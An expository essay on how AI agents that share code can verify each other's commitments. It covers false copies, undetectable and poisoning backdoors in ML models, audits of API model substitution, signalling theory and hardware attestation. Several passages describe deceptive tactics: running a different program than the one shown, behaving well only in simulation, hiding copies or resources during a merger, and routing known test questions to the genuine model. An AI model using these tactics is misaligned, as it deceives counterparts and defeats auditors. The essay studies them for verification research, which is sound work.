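Every result above assumes that the code a program reads is the code that will choose the other side's action. Critch and colleagues build this into their definitions by giving each agent a valid copy of its own source code to hand over. One of the practical obstacles DiGiovanni and Clifton list is that a player has to demonstrate that the code it shared governs its behaviour.

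Suppose Birch sends Alder the text of FairBot but runs DefectBot on its server. Alder's FairBot finds a valid proof that the program it was given will cooperate. An ε-grounded program would simulate that text and get the same answer. If Alder had submitted CliqueBot, Birch could have sent an exact copy of it. In each case Alder's program cooperates and Birch's server defects, so Alder gets 0 and Birch gets 5.

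## Showing a false copy, and ways to prevent it

Birch got 5 by sending Alder one program and running another. Some writers on conflict between future AI systems have hoped that inspection would prevent this. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* is about artificial general intelligences (AGIs), systems with at least the broad abilities of a person. Clifton suggests that an AGI could copy itself and let its counterpart study the copies until the counterpart was satisfied that it understood the AGI's commitments. This gives Clifton some hope that AGIs could settle disputes that people would fight over.

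A reader asked in the comments how anyone would know that such a copy was real. A co-author of the post called the question important, and knew of no paper on programs that read each other's code that explains how an agent could get enough evidence that the code it received was real. The co-authors had assumed that AGIs might solve this in ways people can't foresee. But AGIs might also find unforeseen ways to deceive each other, and the co-author who replied couldn't say whether checking or deceiving would improve more as both sides became smarter.

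### Inspecting a copy that isn't in charge

Alder might ask to read the code and parameters on the machine that Birch's agent uses to send its messages. That would show what is on the machine, but another reader of the post pointed out that the program there could be a modified copy that a more capable original uses as its negotiator. Alder could then learn everything about that copy, which doesn't control whether Birch's results are sent.

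Or the program might be the one that normally acts for Birch, while other copies exist elsewhere. Alder would have to keep track of all of them, including offline copies that will start on a set date or after some event, but inspecting one copy doesn't reveal how many others exist. Spare copies don't prove bad faith either. Letting a stranger read and copy an agent is dangerous if no other copy exists, so an honest agent has good reason to keep a backup.

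A digital signature wouldn't prove that an agent is running the program it shows, because an agent that knows its own private key can sign any program. The same reader thought that somebody else would have to hold the key, or that a trusted third party would have to run the server and vouch for what is on it. Processors that report which program they have loaded are an attempt to provide that assurance in hardware.

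If Alder runs the copy to see what it does, the copy might work out that it is in a simulation and cooperate only there. Cooper and colleagues' simulating programs can't do this, but an agent that reads mail and checks the time has far more evidence about whether it is in a simulation. Alder would do better to read the agent's real intentions from its code without running it, if that were possible.

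### A true copy that nobody can read

In a short forum post, Marcellino shares Leskelä's doubt that it would be, since the "code" will probably be a neural network. One commenter guessed that superintelligences would no longer be neural networks once AI had been improving itself for long enough.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger result for some networks, that they can contain backdoors no one can detect. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The classifier does well when the bank tests it on applications it has held back, but the company has planted a backdoor and kept a secret key to it. With the key, the company can get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount.

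In the formal definition, an honest trainer produces a classifier h that answers +1 or −1. A dishonest trainer produces a classifier h̃ and a key. For any input x, the key makes it easy to compute a nearby input x′ with

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish h̃ from h without the key. How hard this is to achieve depends on what the inspector can see, and Goldwasser and colleagues consider two cases.

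If an inspector can only submit inputs and see the answers, a dishonest trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor in any classifier, assuming secure digital signatures exist. Without the backdoor's key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the original and altered classifiers disagree. Even someone who has seen altered inputs that trigger the backdoor can't make a new one without the key.

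An inspector who can read every weight (the model's learned parameters) is harder to fool, and the proof covers only two simple kinds of model, both built on randomly drawn features. The trainer uses the prescribed algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. The inspector can't detect the backdoor even with access to the weights, the training data and those random numbers. For one kind of model, the proof assumes that lattice problems are infeasible to solve, and for the other, that it is infeasible to find a group of fully interconnected points hidden in a random network.

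The stronger result from Goldwasser and colleagues shows that a complete and genuine copy isn't always enough to rule out a hidden trigger. It doesn't establish that Birch could hide a plan to defect in a language model whose weights Alder can read, because they leave open whether the result extends to other popular training methods. Alder is worse off if it can only query Birch's network, because the network could pass every test Alder has time to run and still have a trigger that only Birch knows.

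Attackers often plant backdoors by poisoning, which means adding wrongly labelled examples to the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a backdoor planted only through such labels can't have the one-sided secrecy of a digital signature. If training can teach a network the hidden trigger condition from labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can learn it the same way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's and defender's success rose together when the condition was simple, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

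This helps Alder less than it helps a company whose training data an outsider has poisoned. The defender needs examples that trigger the backdoor, and Alder may have none until Birch defects. Birch also makes its own network, so it can choose the random numbers or write the weights directly, and Kaneko excludes both cases from the result.

Repairing the finished network is difficult. Goldwasser and colleagues show that backdoors based on signatures can survive further training. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor, but only if the defender knows roughly how large a change to the input triggers it. A more thorough remedy is to control how the network is made. The bank could supply the random numbers itself, or take them from several servers of which at least one is honest, and demand proof that the company ran the training correctly. Producing this proof requires much more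 work from the company than the training alone. It also helps only a bank that is buying computing power and already knows what training it wants.

### Building a new agent together

Years earlier, Dai had proposed something similar for whole agents. Two AIs that can't verify each other would make a new one that both can trust:

1. One AI proposes a joint decision procedure, the other makes a counter-proposal, and they bargain until they agree.
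2. They build a new AI that follows this procedure, and each monitors the construction.
3. Each transfers all its resources to the new AI.
4. The old AIs shut down.

Dai called the technology needed for this "secure joint construction". AIs that wanted to stay separate could also use it, with each rebuilding itself from scratch while the other watched. Dai therefore thought AIs able to merge could achieve the same things as AIs that know each other's source code.

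Joint construction, if it worked, would prevent most ways of showing a false copy. Each side sees the program that goes into the new AI, so neither has to trust a copy supplied by the other. Copies of the old AIs may survive, but they matter much less if the new AI controls all the resources they could have used. Merging could also seriously affect people. According to *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, AIs that can merge wouldn't need laws to keep the peace among themselves. That weakens the hope, raised by the economist Robin Hanson, that AIs would keep respecting human property because they shared a legal system with people.

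#### Who transfers first?

The side that transfers its resources first seems to risk losing them if the other then refuses. Dai's answer is a fallback rule in the new AI's program. If only Alder transfers, the new AI acts exactly as Alder's AI would have, and likewise for Birch. It carries out the cooperative plan only if both have transferred.

Another participant in the discussion asked for a version that a programmer could actually write as a tournament. Dai imagined a construction service to which each player submits a text. The service builds one machine for each distinct text, with that text as its program. Each player can then hand over its move in the Prisoner's Dilemma to a machine or keep the move for itself. The agreed program cooperates if everyone has submitted it and handed over their moves, and otherwise defects. If Alder and Birch have both submitted that program, Alder's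 payoffs are:

| | Birch hands over | Birch keeps its move and cooperates | Birch keeps its move and defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alder hands over** | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| **Alder keeps its move and cooperates** | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Alder keeps its move and defects** | 1 | 5 | 1 |

In every column, handing over gives Alder at least as high a payoff as either alternative, so Alder can safely go first. The same is true for Birch. A player that submits a different text gains nothing, because the agreed program then defects and limits that player's payoff to 1. Like CliqueBot, the design relies on identical texts, but here the players have agreed on the text beforehand, so a mismatch caused by a stray space is less of a risk.

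#### Does it only move the problem?

The most obvious objection is that nobody has the technology. Dai accepted this and said that the proposal simply assumes the technology exists. Another participant added that rebuilding would take a lot of resources at best, and might be impossible for AIs separated by great distances. In the tournament version the service is honest by definition, so the table shows what joint construction would achieve if it worked. It doesn't show how Alder could check that the machines at the building site do what they appear to do, which is the same problem as checking whether a copy is true. Clifton adds that if AIs need a long time to design successors that others can verify, an AI that stops to do it may fall behind a rival that doesn't.

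In a later discussion of merging, one sceptic raised the deeper objection that a superintelligence able to prove that it always cooperates could also fake the proof. The proposal's defender replied that the plan needs no proof of character, because the AIs can design the process so that any deviation helps the other side. In the defender's version, the AIs build at a jointly monitored site and transfer resources gradually.

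The reply answers the objection as the sceptic put it. With the fallback rule, Alder does at least as well by transferring whether or not Birch is honest, so Birch has no need to prove its honesty and nothing to gain by faking it. But the reply depends on how the new AI is constructed and on the transfer being complete. In the sceptic's business experience, almost every deal included some cheating, and the cheating was new each time. Shutdown was already a visible weak point, since either old AI might stay on when both are supposed to shut down at the same moment. That would be harmless if the survivor had nothing left, but not if it had hidden a tenth of its resources, because the new AI can apply the fallback rule only to resources it knows about.

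Another participant pointed out that bargaining over the design is also difficult, because an AI that has to show its successor's source code may give away whatever it was hiding. Each side might then insist on a neutral arbiter before revealing anything, so the two would need something like a merged AI before they could start to negotiate one.

### Which model is answering?

Businesses that rent language models already face a version of the true-copy question. They send requests over the internet through an interface called an API and get back text. The provider advertises a particular model but could run a cheaper one. If Birch's agent uses a rented model, even Birch may not know which model is making the agent's decisions.

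#### What the audits found

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, audited 31 endpoints (a model as served by one provider) that nine companies offered for four of Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes the weights of these models, so the auditors could run a true copy themselves. They gave the same prompts to the true copy and to each endpoint, then compared the answers. Let k(a, b) measure how many positions in two answers hold the same character. If p and p′ are answers from the true copy, and q and q′ are answers from the endpoint, the test estimates the average value of

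k(p, p′) + k(q, q′) − 2k(p, q).

The test's measure of difference is zero if the endpoint gives each answer as often as the true copy does. It is large if answers from the same source resemble each other more than they resemble answers from the other source. In trials on known alterations, the test caught a median of 77.4% with about ten answers per prompt. In the summer of 2024, 11 of the 31 endpoints failed the test, and no audit cost more than a dollar.

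A failed test shows that the answers differ from those of Meta's weights, but not why. The provider might have switched models, stored the weights at lower precision to save memory (quantization), added a watermark or made a mistake in its settings. Some endpoints' answers differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as a different model's would have.

Evidence of outright substitution is stronger for unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 "shadow APIs", which resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini in places where the official service is unavailable. Researchers had used them in 187 academic papers. The team tested eight models from each of three resellers by fingerprinting, which means sending each endpoint a fixed set of questions and finding the known model whose answers are most similar. Of the 24 endpoints,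 11 matched a model other than the one advertised. At two of the resellers, "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Two endpoints sold as Gemini-2.0-flash matched its successor, so not every mismatch was a downgrade.

A model that passes the fingerprint test can still perform far worse than it does through the official API. Gemini-2.5-flash passed at all three resellers, but answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.82% through the official API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced. A substitute model can also score close to the one it replaces. Qwen2.5-7B, which one reseller apparently served in place of GPT-4o-mini, nearly equalled it on a graduate-level science test and fell well behind only in competition mathematics.

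In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten commercial gateways, services that offer many companies' models through one connection. Besides comparing answers, they held 25-turn conversations in which they told the model a preference, changed it midway and asked for it at the end. They found models swapped without notice, gateways that lost earlier parts of the conversation, and charges that differed from the published prices.

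#### What the tests can miss

Honest providers also change the text that a model produces, for instance by adding their own instructions to each request. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this leads to a false accusation. The study tested five models with each of three added system messages, the shortest a single space, and left the weights unchanged. Gao and colleagues' test wrongly reported a different model in 10 of the 15 cases, and another text-based test did so in 8. Wang and colleagues' own test records which tool the model picks when several would do the job equally well, rather than how it words its answers. It raised one false alarm and told apart all 630 pairs of different models tested.

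Allowing for honest variation makes a test less sensitive. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, recalibrated two earlier tests to accept a wide range of legitimate settings. With 200 requests, neither could then detect a provider that swapped the model in 10% of its answers. The company's new test looks for individual answers that the advertised model would have been very unlikely to write. It wrongly flagged each of 26 honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time, and in 13 of 16 settings it caught 10% substitution at least 69% of the time. But its success could depend on who served the substitute. It caught an older Qwen model 69% of the time when the answers came from one provider, but never when they came from the model developer's own platform.

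Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a provider expecting an audit could recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model, just as a copy might behave well only in a simulation. Auditors can respond with fresh, private questions. Mixing genuine and substitute answers is harder to counter. Wang and colleagues found that their test no longer caught GPT-4o-mini standing in for GPT-4o once half the requests went to the genuine model. A provider that mixes this much gives up half its savings, so auditing still limits the fraud. Auditing protects Alder much less, because Birch would need to make the substitution only once, at noon, whereas a provider has to substitute often to save much money.

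An endpoint that passes a test one day may also run a different model the next. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 endpoints from ten providers over more than four months. The checks used log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each piece of its answer, and found 37 suspected changes. All but three affected open-weight models, whose users might have expected the published weights to stay the same.

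Log probabilities reveal more than text does, and Cai and colleagues consider them the best evidence that software alone can provide. But providers can decline to supply them, and the auditor needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison. Even honest providers' servers give slightly different results. When the team set two models to always choose the most likely next word, the answers from commercial APIs never exactly matched those from their own machines. The team concludes that no software method reliably catches a determined provider, and that the most robust solution is hardware that can attest to which model it is running.

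## How much forgery cooperation can survive

None of the checks described so far catches every fake, meaning an agent that presents a commitment it won't keep. Alder can still use an imperfect check if it knows roughly how often the check passes a fake and how many agents are fakes.

### When trust pays and when faking pays

Suppose Alder deals with many agents, and each makes Birch's promise to cooperate if Alder does and defect otherwise. Genuine agents keep the promise, and fakes always defect. Let p be the probability that an agent that passed Alder's check is genuine. If Alder cooperates, it gets 3 from a genuine agent and 0 from a fake, so 3p on average. If Alder defects, it gets 1 either way. Cooperating is therefore better when 3p is more than 1, so p must be above one third. The threshold is higher if betrayal does more damage. If a fake left Alder with −3 instead of 0, p would have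 to be above two thirds.

The value of p depends on how common genuine agents are, as well as on the check. If a share g of agents are genuine and always pass, and each fake passes with probability f, then

p = g / (g + (1 − g)f).

Suppose 20 out of 100 agents are genuine (g = 0.2) and half of the fakes pass the check (f = 0.5). Then 20 genuine agents and 40 fakes pass, so p is 20/60, or one third, and Alder does equally well whether or not it trusts them. In general, Alder does better by trusting the agents that pass when f is below 2g/(1 − g). If only 5% of agents are genuine, the check can pass at most about one fake in ten for trust to be worthwhile. If more than a third are genuine, Alder does better trusting everyone without a check than trusting no one.

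Gao and colleagues' test missed altered models about 23% of the time. A check that missed fakes at that rate would be good enough if more than about 10% of agents were genuine.

The agents have a calculation of their own. If Alder trusts everyone who passes, an honest agent gets 3. A fake gets 5 if it passes and 1 if it doesn't, so if faking costs c, its expected payoff is

5f + (1 − f) − c = 1 + 4f − c.

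This is more than 3 when f is above (2 + c)/4. A fake that costs nothing therefore does better than an honest commitment if it passes more than half the time. If faking costs 1, it has to pass more than three quarters of the time, and if it costs 2, it never does better. When honest commitment also has a cost, only the difference between the two costs matters.

In this formula, f is the pass rate of the best fake an agent can make. Cheating agents will copy whatever works, so a check's record against a fixed collection of fakes overstates its reliability.

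Even a check that makes honesty the better choice may not get cooperation started. At f = 0.4, if Alder already trusts agents that pass, an honest agent gets 3 and an agent with a free fake gets 2.6 on average. But Alder will trust them only if more than one agent in six is genuine. If fewer are, Alder trusts nobody, everyone gets 1, and no agent gains by making its commitment genuine.

### Gauthier's condition

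The philosopher David Gauthier made a similar calculation about people in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compared "straightforward maximizers", who break an agreement whenever doing so benefits them, with "constrained maximizers", who keep agreements with others they take to be like themselves. As MacIntosh outlines the argument in *Two Gauthiers?*, acquiring the constrained disposition is rational because it brings the highest practically attainable payoff in dealings with similar people, and once someone has it, acting on it is rational too.

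Constrained maximizers do well if everyone can see everyone's disposition and badly if nobody can. Gauthier thought people were "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but without certainty. Let g now be the share of constrained maximizers, t the probability that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and f the probability that a straightforward maximizer fools a constrained one. With Alder and Birch's payoffs, a constrained maximizer expects 1 + 2gt − (1 − g)f, and a straightforward one expects 1 + 4gf. The constrained disposition pays better when

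t/f > 2 + (1 − g)/(2g).

This inequality combines both break-even points from the opening calculation. If t is 1, the 2 alone would require f to be below one half, which is the break-even point for an agent deciding whether to fake. The fraction alone would require f to be below 2g/(1 − g), which is the break-even point for Alder deciding whether to trust. Gauthier's people make both decisions at once, so their condition is stricter than either. With 20% constrained maximizers and perfect recognition among them, f has to be below one quarter, while either condition alone would only require it to be below one half.

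*Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (McClennen 2009) describes Gauthier's conclusion as holding only "under certain conditions", and the inequality shows how demanding those conditions can be. Philosophers mostly dispute the last step. Critics can accept that the disposition is beneficial and still deny that keeping a promise is rational once the other side has cooperated and the agent would gain more by defecting. This dispute doesn't apply to an AI agent that a device has really bound, because the agent can no longer choose to defect.

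### Why faking has to be costly

Gauthier's condition takes the chance of being fooled as given. In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank tried to explain what keeps that chance low. He argued that emotions such as guilt commit people to keeping promises, and that others can partly see these emotions in signs, such as blushing, that are hard to produce at will. If anyone could easily produce a sign, cheats would produce it too, and it would no longer be informative. Frank compared these signs to the deep croaks of large toads, which are evidence of size because small toads can't make them. A signal that is as hard for honest agents to produce as for dishonest ones doesn't help to tell them apart.

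Frank also saw that checking lowers the checker's payoff, which prevents honest agents from taking over completely. Suppose a perfect check lowers Alder's payoff by 0.25 per agent. Checking yields 1 + 2g − 0.25 on average, and trusting everyone unchecked yields 3g. Once more than 75% of agents are genuine, Alder does better by not checking. Fakes then get 5 every time, so faking becomes attractive again and the share of genuine agents falls.

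### Secret handshakes

Arthur Robson's *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990) considers a signal that doesn't reduce the sender's payoff. In a population of defectors, a mutant appears that gives this signal, the "secret handshake", cooperates with anyone who gives it too and defects against everyone else. If a share x of the population uses the handshake, a handshaker averages 1 + 2x while the defectors still get 1, so handshakers spread.

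But a mimic that gives the handshake and then defects averages 1 + 4x, because faking the handshake doesn't reduce its payoff and always works. Robson therefore concludes that the better outcome can last only temporarily in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. In a coordination game, where each player does best by matching the other, the handshake can permanently move a population from a bad convention to a good one, because a mimic gains nothing by acting differently from its partner.

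*Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (Wiseman and Yilankaya, 1999) studies a handshake that lowers the sender's payoff. After mimics have made one handshake useless, mutants with a different one can invade the defectors, and the population cycles between cooperation and defection. A signal that cheats will eventually copy can therefore still be worth having if a new one can replace it. In the working paper, cooperation occurs half the time on average as mutations become very rare, while the published version gives only "a positive fraction of the time". In simulations with more frequent mutations, cooperation could last for long periods.

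### A check that makes mistakes both ways

So far, genuine agents have always passed Alder's check. If they sometimes fail, another problem arises. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) found that when one player moves first, even slight noise in what the other player sees eliminates the first mover's gain from committing.

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the claim with a game like Bagwell's. The leader chooses S or C, and the follower then does the same, with these payoffs (the leader's first):

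| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The follower does best by matching the leader. If it sees the leader's move, the leader plays S and gets 4.80. But if the follower instead sees a signal that is wrong 1% of the time, and is certain that the leader plays S, it will treat a "C" signal as an error and play S anyway. The leader can then switch to C and get 6.40, so both playing S is not an equilibrium. The only equilibrium without randomising is for both to play C, which gives the leader 3.20, the same as if it could not commit.

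Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that the result depends on excluding mixed strategies, in which players choose at random with set probabilities. When the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome with perfect observation. In Huck and Müller's version with 1% noise, the leader plays S 99% of the time. The follower always plays S after an "S" signal and about 49% of the time after a "C" signal. The follower has a reason to take the signal into account because the leader occasionally plays C.

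The experiment supports van Damme and Hurkens. Economics students played five rounds, each against a new opponent, with 20 leaders at each noise level. With 1% noise, 13 leaders played S in the first round and 19 in the last. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. With no noise, it varied between 14 and 17, which Huck and Müller attribute partly to boredom.

The same reasoning applies to Alder's check. As long as genuine agents always pass, a failure proves an agent is fake, and Alder will act on it. But if genuine agents sometimes fail and Alder is certain that Birch is genuine, Alder will excuse a failure, and Birch can then fake its commitment without risk. With a check that is wrong 1% of the time in each direction, Alder and Birch's payoffs give a mixed equilibrium in which Birch's commitment is genuine about 98% of the time. Alder trusts every pass and about 49% of failures.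 Alder's average payoff is about 2.94 and Birch's is about 2.99, so the errors reduce their payoffs very little.

A cost of observing the leader can undermine commitment as much as noise can. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, if the follower has to pay even a small amount to observe the leader, equilibrium payoffs are the same as if it couldn't observe the leader. A follower who is already sure what the leader did has no reason to pay. Randomising can help here too. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) lets the follower in a contest choose how precise a signal to buy, and finds a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

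### Partial transparency

Results on program equilibrium usually assume that programs can read each other perfectly. Bachi, Ghosh and Neeman (2010), in *Prisoner's Dilemma with Talk*, rely on a similar assumption for players who learn each other's strategies in conversation. They show that any feasible and individually rational outcome is possible if the players observe those strategies with certainty.

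*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) defines the cases between full transparency and none. Let Σ be a finite set of programs that either firm may submit. A *transparency map* τ takes the program π that Birch submits and returns τ(π), a list of probabilities for the programs in Σ. Alder's program receives this list instead of Birch's code. Under full transparency, the list gives probability 1 to the true program. Under no transparency, the list is the same whatever Birch submits, and choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the base game.

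Partial information about the other program may not help players cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has *undetectable deviations* if, for any program it might submit, any input and any action, it could instead submit a program that takes that action on that input and looks the same to the other player. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, equilibria without randomising have exactly the same outcomes as in the base game, so both players defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Birch's trick of showing FairBot and running DefectBot is a deviation of this sort. Testing a program from outside can also allow such deviations, because Birch can change what its program does on any input that Alder didn't test.

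#### The experiment

Duclaux and colleagues then varied the amount of information in a Prisoner's Dilemma with eight programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot with a limit on proof length, and several that simulate the other program. Each program worked out what it would do against every opponent it might be facing, and cooperated if the opponents it would cooperate with had a total probability of at least α, its caution level.

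The transparency level t is the fraction of the uncertainty about the other program's identity that the signal removes on average. Eight equally likely programs give 3 bits of uncertainty, so at t = 0.5 the signal removes 1.5 bits on average. In one version, the signals mixed up programs that behaved alike, and in the other, programs with similar code. Duclaux and colleagues computed the equilibria at each transparency level and simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs became more common.

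Full cooperation appeared suddenly. At α = 0.8 with the behavioural signals, every equilibrium was mutual defection at t = 0.47. At t = 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium existed, and every simulated population reached it. More cautious programs needed more transparency, as these lowest levels of t for full cooperation show:

| Caution level α | Signals based on behaviour | Signals based on code |
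|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Programs that demanded certainty cooperated only under full transparency. Below the threshold, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of t, where they cycled much as Wiseman and Yilankaya's did. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium above the threshold, but no simulated population ended in it.

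Under full transparency, each player in a fully cooperative equilibrium used FairBot with probability at least 1/9. The rest of the time, players could use CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and a program that makes whatever move its opponent would make against CooperateBot. The chance of meeting FairBot made it unprofitable to exploit these two programs.

This is good evidence that cooperation can survive a very blurred view of the other player, but weaker evidence that it can survive forgery, because the signals always depended on the program a player really submitted, and none of the eight programs was designed to pass for another. Duclaux and colleagues also leave open whether more transparency always helps.

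#### The proofs in Lean

Duclaux and colleagues wrote their theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines, which cover programs with limits on proof length under both full and partial transparency. The proofs establish the outcome for 69 of the 78 possible pairs among twelve programs.

The other nine pairs depend on an open question in logic. A program can fail to find a proof of at most k characters, but a proof *that the search failed* may need more than k characters, and nobody knows how many more. Two of these pairs affect the experiment, and the table assumes that the proofs of failure don't fit within k characters. If they do fit, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but it also appears in some separate ranges at low transparency, so there is no single threshold.

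Critch and colleagues had posed one of the settled cases as an open problem. They asked what happens when FairBot meets the program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Each program is the other with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped. In the proof system that Duclaux and colleagues use, swapping the two words throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and the other program cooperates.

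The proofs also correct an example from Critch and colleagues, a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you will defect". They had expected it to cooperate with CooperateBot. But a proof that the program defects would also prove this statement, because the "if" part would be false. By Löb's theorem, the program therefore always defects when its limit is large enough.

### Cooperating with similar programs

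*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) studies programs whose only information about each other is a single number measuring how differently the two make the decision at hand. In the paper's example, each firm chooses a threshold, and its program cooperates if the number it receives is at or below that threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program.

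If both firms choose a threshold of 1, both programs always cooperate. If Birch lowers its threshold by a small amount d, its program defects with probability 2d, because the threshold is lower and the gap is wider. The wider gap also makes Alder's program defect with probability d. In the example, a successful defector gets 4, so Birch gains 2d from its own defections but loses 3d from Alder's, which leaves it worse off. If a successful defector got 5, as in Alder and Birch's table, Birch would average 3 + d − 2d², which is more than the 3 it gets from mutual cooperation when d is small. This signal can therefore support cooperation only when the gain from defecting is modest.

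With a suitable measure of difference, the programs can sustain any individually rational outcome, just as programs that read each other's full code can. Cruder measures can rule out the lopsided deals that full transparency allows. Oesterheld and colleagues prove this for symmetric games where each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff. In these games, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff if the measure is symmetric, lowest between copies and uninformative at high values.

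They also trained neural networks to play a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma. Networks that started from random settings ended in mutual defection. When they first trained the networks to do well against copies of themselves and against random opponents, 26 of 28 pairs learned to cooperate partially. The average payoff was −2.77, compared with −1 for full cooperation and −5 for mutual defection.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, propose a different theory, partly to describe how language models reason about similarity scores. An agent considering a change of strategy assumes that the other agent will make the same change with probability b. If b is 0, this gives the ordinary Nash equilibrium, and if b is 1, the agents choose as exact copies would. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, full cooperation is the only equilibrium once b is above one half. With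 Alder and Birch's payoffs, switching outright from cooperation to defection yields 5(1 − b) + b, or 1 + 4(1 − b), which is also the payoff from a free fake that passes with probability 1 − b.

As with FairBot, critics can object that Birch's switch doesn't cause Alder's, and an agent that considers only what its choice causes will defect however high b is. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid this objection by analysing how the firms choose their programs in advance.

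Both theories work only if the similarity score is true. Kundu and colleagues point out that a score justifies cooperation only if it is evidence of how the other agent will act, and that someone could manipulate an agent with a fabricated score. They advise against using similarity signals that nobody can verify.

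## Secure hardware that reports which program is running

Most of Alder's checks so far have relied on evidence from Birch, such as a file, a copy or a set of answers. In remote attestation, the evidence comes from the processor in Birch's machine. The processor reports which software it has loaded and signs the report with a key meant to be inaccessible to Birch. That software runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of the processor meant to keep a program's memory and behaviour out of the machine owner's reach.

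Many server processors already include TEEs. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares real hardware with others. Ordinarily, whoever runs the host can read and change anything in a virtual machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that AMD's chips prevent this by encrypting the virtual machine's memory with a key that the host's software never has, and by detecting that software's attempts to alter the memory.

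### From loading a program to checking its report

AMD's version of attestation has four steps, and Intel's is similar:

1. As Birch's virtual machine starts, a small security processor on the chip hashes what goes into its memory, one block at a time. Each new hash also covers the previous one: Dᵢ = H(Dᵢ₋₁, contents of block i, its address and permissions). The last hash is the *measurement*. Loading the same blocks in a different order gives a different measurement.
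2. The running program requests a report and supplies 64 bytes of its own choosing to go in it. The security processor adds the measurement and the version of the chip's firmware (its built-in software). It signs the report with a key derived from secrets that AMD put in the chip during manufacture.
3. Alder checks the signature and traces the key to AMD, which publishes a certificate for each chip's key. A chain of signatures links the certificate to AMD's root key. Alder should keep its own copy of the public root key, because someone on the network could substitute a false one. It should also check that AMD hasn't revoked the certificate.
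4. Alder checks that the firmware is recent enough, that debugging is off and that the measurement matches the program it expects.

Alder can work out which measurement to expect by building the program from the agreed source code, but its build must match the running program byte for byte. Even a timestamp added by the compiler would change the measurement. The check is therefore as strict as CliqueBot's, although Alder can list several measurements that it will accept.

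### Two agents exchange reports

Suppose Alder and Birch agree on a program that sends a firm's complete results if the other firm is running the same program, and each loads it into a TEE. Alder's program sends Birch's a random number. Birch's program creates a key pair for an encrypted connection, hashes the public key together with the random number, and puts the hash in the 64 bytes of its report. Alder's program can then use the random number to check that the report is new, and the public key to check that the connection ends inside the reported program and not in another process on Birch's server. Alder's program identifies itself to Birch's in the same way, and neither sends results until both checks succeed.

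*InterSAGE* (2026) proposes a similar challenge and response for AI agents, followed by a session token tied to one running copy of an agent. The two machines can have different makers. *AI Identity* (2026) describes CrossGuard, which lets Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP machines verify each other.

A report can also show which program produced a particular answer. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), a public program f receives a public input x and a secret s, and returns r = f(x, s). The report contains the measurement of f and a hash of x and r. Anyone with the source code of f can check that it produced r from x, without seeing s. The paper uses this to show that a guardrail, a program that screens an agent's answers, ran. Birch could likewise keep its agent's instructions secret while letting Alder read the program that enforces the agreement.

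### What a valid report leaves open

A valid report shows that a genuine chip with a certain firmware version loaded certain software, and that this software supplied the 64 bytes. Asad and colleagues stress that the measurement identifies the code but does not show that the code is correct or secure. A program with a loophole in its definition of "complete results" would therefore pass every check.

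The measurement also covers only what the machine loads at the start. It leaves out code the program downloads and files it opens later, which may include a language model's weights. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes a remedy in which the measured program hashes the weights as it loads them and adds the hash to the evidence. Alder then knows which weights Birch is using, but not how they will behave.

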